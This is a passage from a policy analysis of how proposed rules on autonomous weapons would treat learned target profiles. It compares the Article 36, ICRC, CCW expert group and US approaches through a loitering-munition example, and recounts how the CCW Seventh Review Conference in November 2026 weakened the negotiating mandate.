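It is also unclear what counts as changing a profile. Suppose a weapon's target is specified as "artillery" and the weapon retrains its recognition model during flight. The specification stays the same, but the set of things that match it changes. A government could argue that the target parameters have not changed, so human approval is not needed. The Chair's revised draft also referred to "material" changes, which leaves room for dispute over how far a model can drift before the change is material. Turkey recorded that it read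 the relevant subparagraph as permitting autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier.

The Chair's summary of the adopted report and Human Rights Watch's summary include neither a ban on profiles of people nor a rule restricting profiles to objects that are military by nature. The July draft also contained neither, although the December 2025 draft had included the restriction. No version discussed so far sets an acceptable rate of false matches. Leaving this out is probably wise, since the same rate can be harmless over a desert and disastrous in a suburb, but it lets governments disagree about whether a profile is good enough.

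The loss of the references to design and development is the oddest of these gaps. Designers choose a learned profile's training examples and threshold long before a commander sees the weapon. Rules that begin at the point of use can't stop anyone from building a bad profile, though they can stop someone from activating it.

### One munition under each proposal

The loitering munition from the earlier comparison of a desert and a suburb shows where the proposals differ. Suppose now that its target profile is learned and covers artillery in general, and that the makers froze the profile after training.

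Testers would first have to check whether the profile describes people. Photographs of towed howitzers usually show a crew standing around the gun, so the model may have learned to recognise the crew. Testers could erase the crew from the test images and see whether the scores fall. If the weapon needs the human figures to make a match, both Article 36's ban and the ICRC's should apply, even though the maker sincerely describes it as an anti-artillery weapon. The verdicts below assume that the weapon passes this test.

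| Proposal | Ten minutes over the surveyed desert | Six hours over the suburb | A version that retrains itself in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Banned on the literal reading; allowed if tests show what else it matches | Not allowed | Banned |
| ICRC | Allowed only if users can explain and predict its matches | Not allowed | Banned, because users cannot predict it |
| Expert group's text | Allowed | Unlawful on these figures, but each state judges for itself | Unclear |
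| United States | Allowed after senior review | Hard to justify under existing law; the commander judges | No specific ban; depends on testing and review |

A strict ban has a drawback in the desert, where the chance of a false match is only about one in 5,000. Forbidding the operation because nobody can name the features the model uses would protect hardly anyone, and might lead the commander to shell the area instead. Defenders of the ban can answer that a rule on weapons has to cover every place an army might take them, and that a munition bought for the desert may later be used over a town.

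In the suburb, all four lead towards the same answer for different reasons. The munition has about a 77% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and a commander who knew this could hardly claim to be directing the attack at a gun. But to reach that conclusion under existing law, somebody has to work out this figure or something like it. The rules proposed by Article 36 and the ICRC would stop the operation without the calculation, because civilian vehicles that could trigger a strike are mixed in with the guns. This is the better argument for specific rules, since a rushed or badly informed staff is more likely to notice that a place is a suburb than to estimate m correctly.

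The proposals differ most clearly on the self-training version. Article 36's proposal bans it by name, while under the expert group's text, retraining may not count as a change to the target parameters. A future instrument could close this gap by stating that a change to a learned model counts as such a change if it alters what the weapon will strike.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Support for rules looked strong. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the CCW decides by consensus,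 so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a binding protocol, with a draft in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | Negotiations on a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not a binding protocol |
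| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Russia | More discussion, with no commitment to negotiate |

Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) is the source for the positions of France, Germany and the United States. It cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

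Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates continued informally to get around the veto. Løvold describes how the wording weakened during the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases were gone.

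The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Most commentators focused on the word "negotiate", but the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter as much for target profiles. A ban on profiles of people would be a prohibition, and limiting profiles to objects that are military by nature would be a restriction. The mandate doesn't rule out either rule, so a state can still propose them in 2027, but it would need Russian and American consent to get them into the text.

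Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Groups of willing states negotiated both the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions that way. A similar treaty could include Article 36's bans in full, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and neither country has joined either of the earlier treaties.
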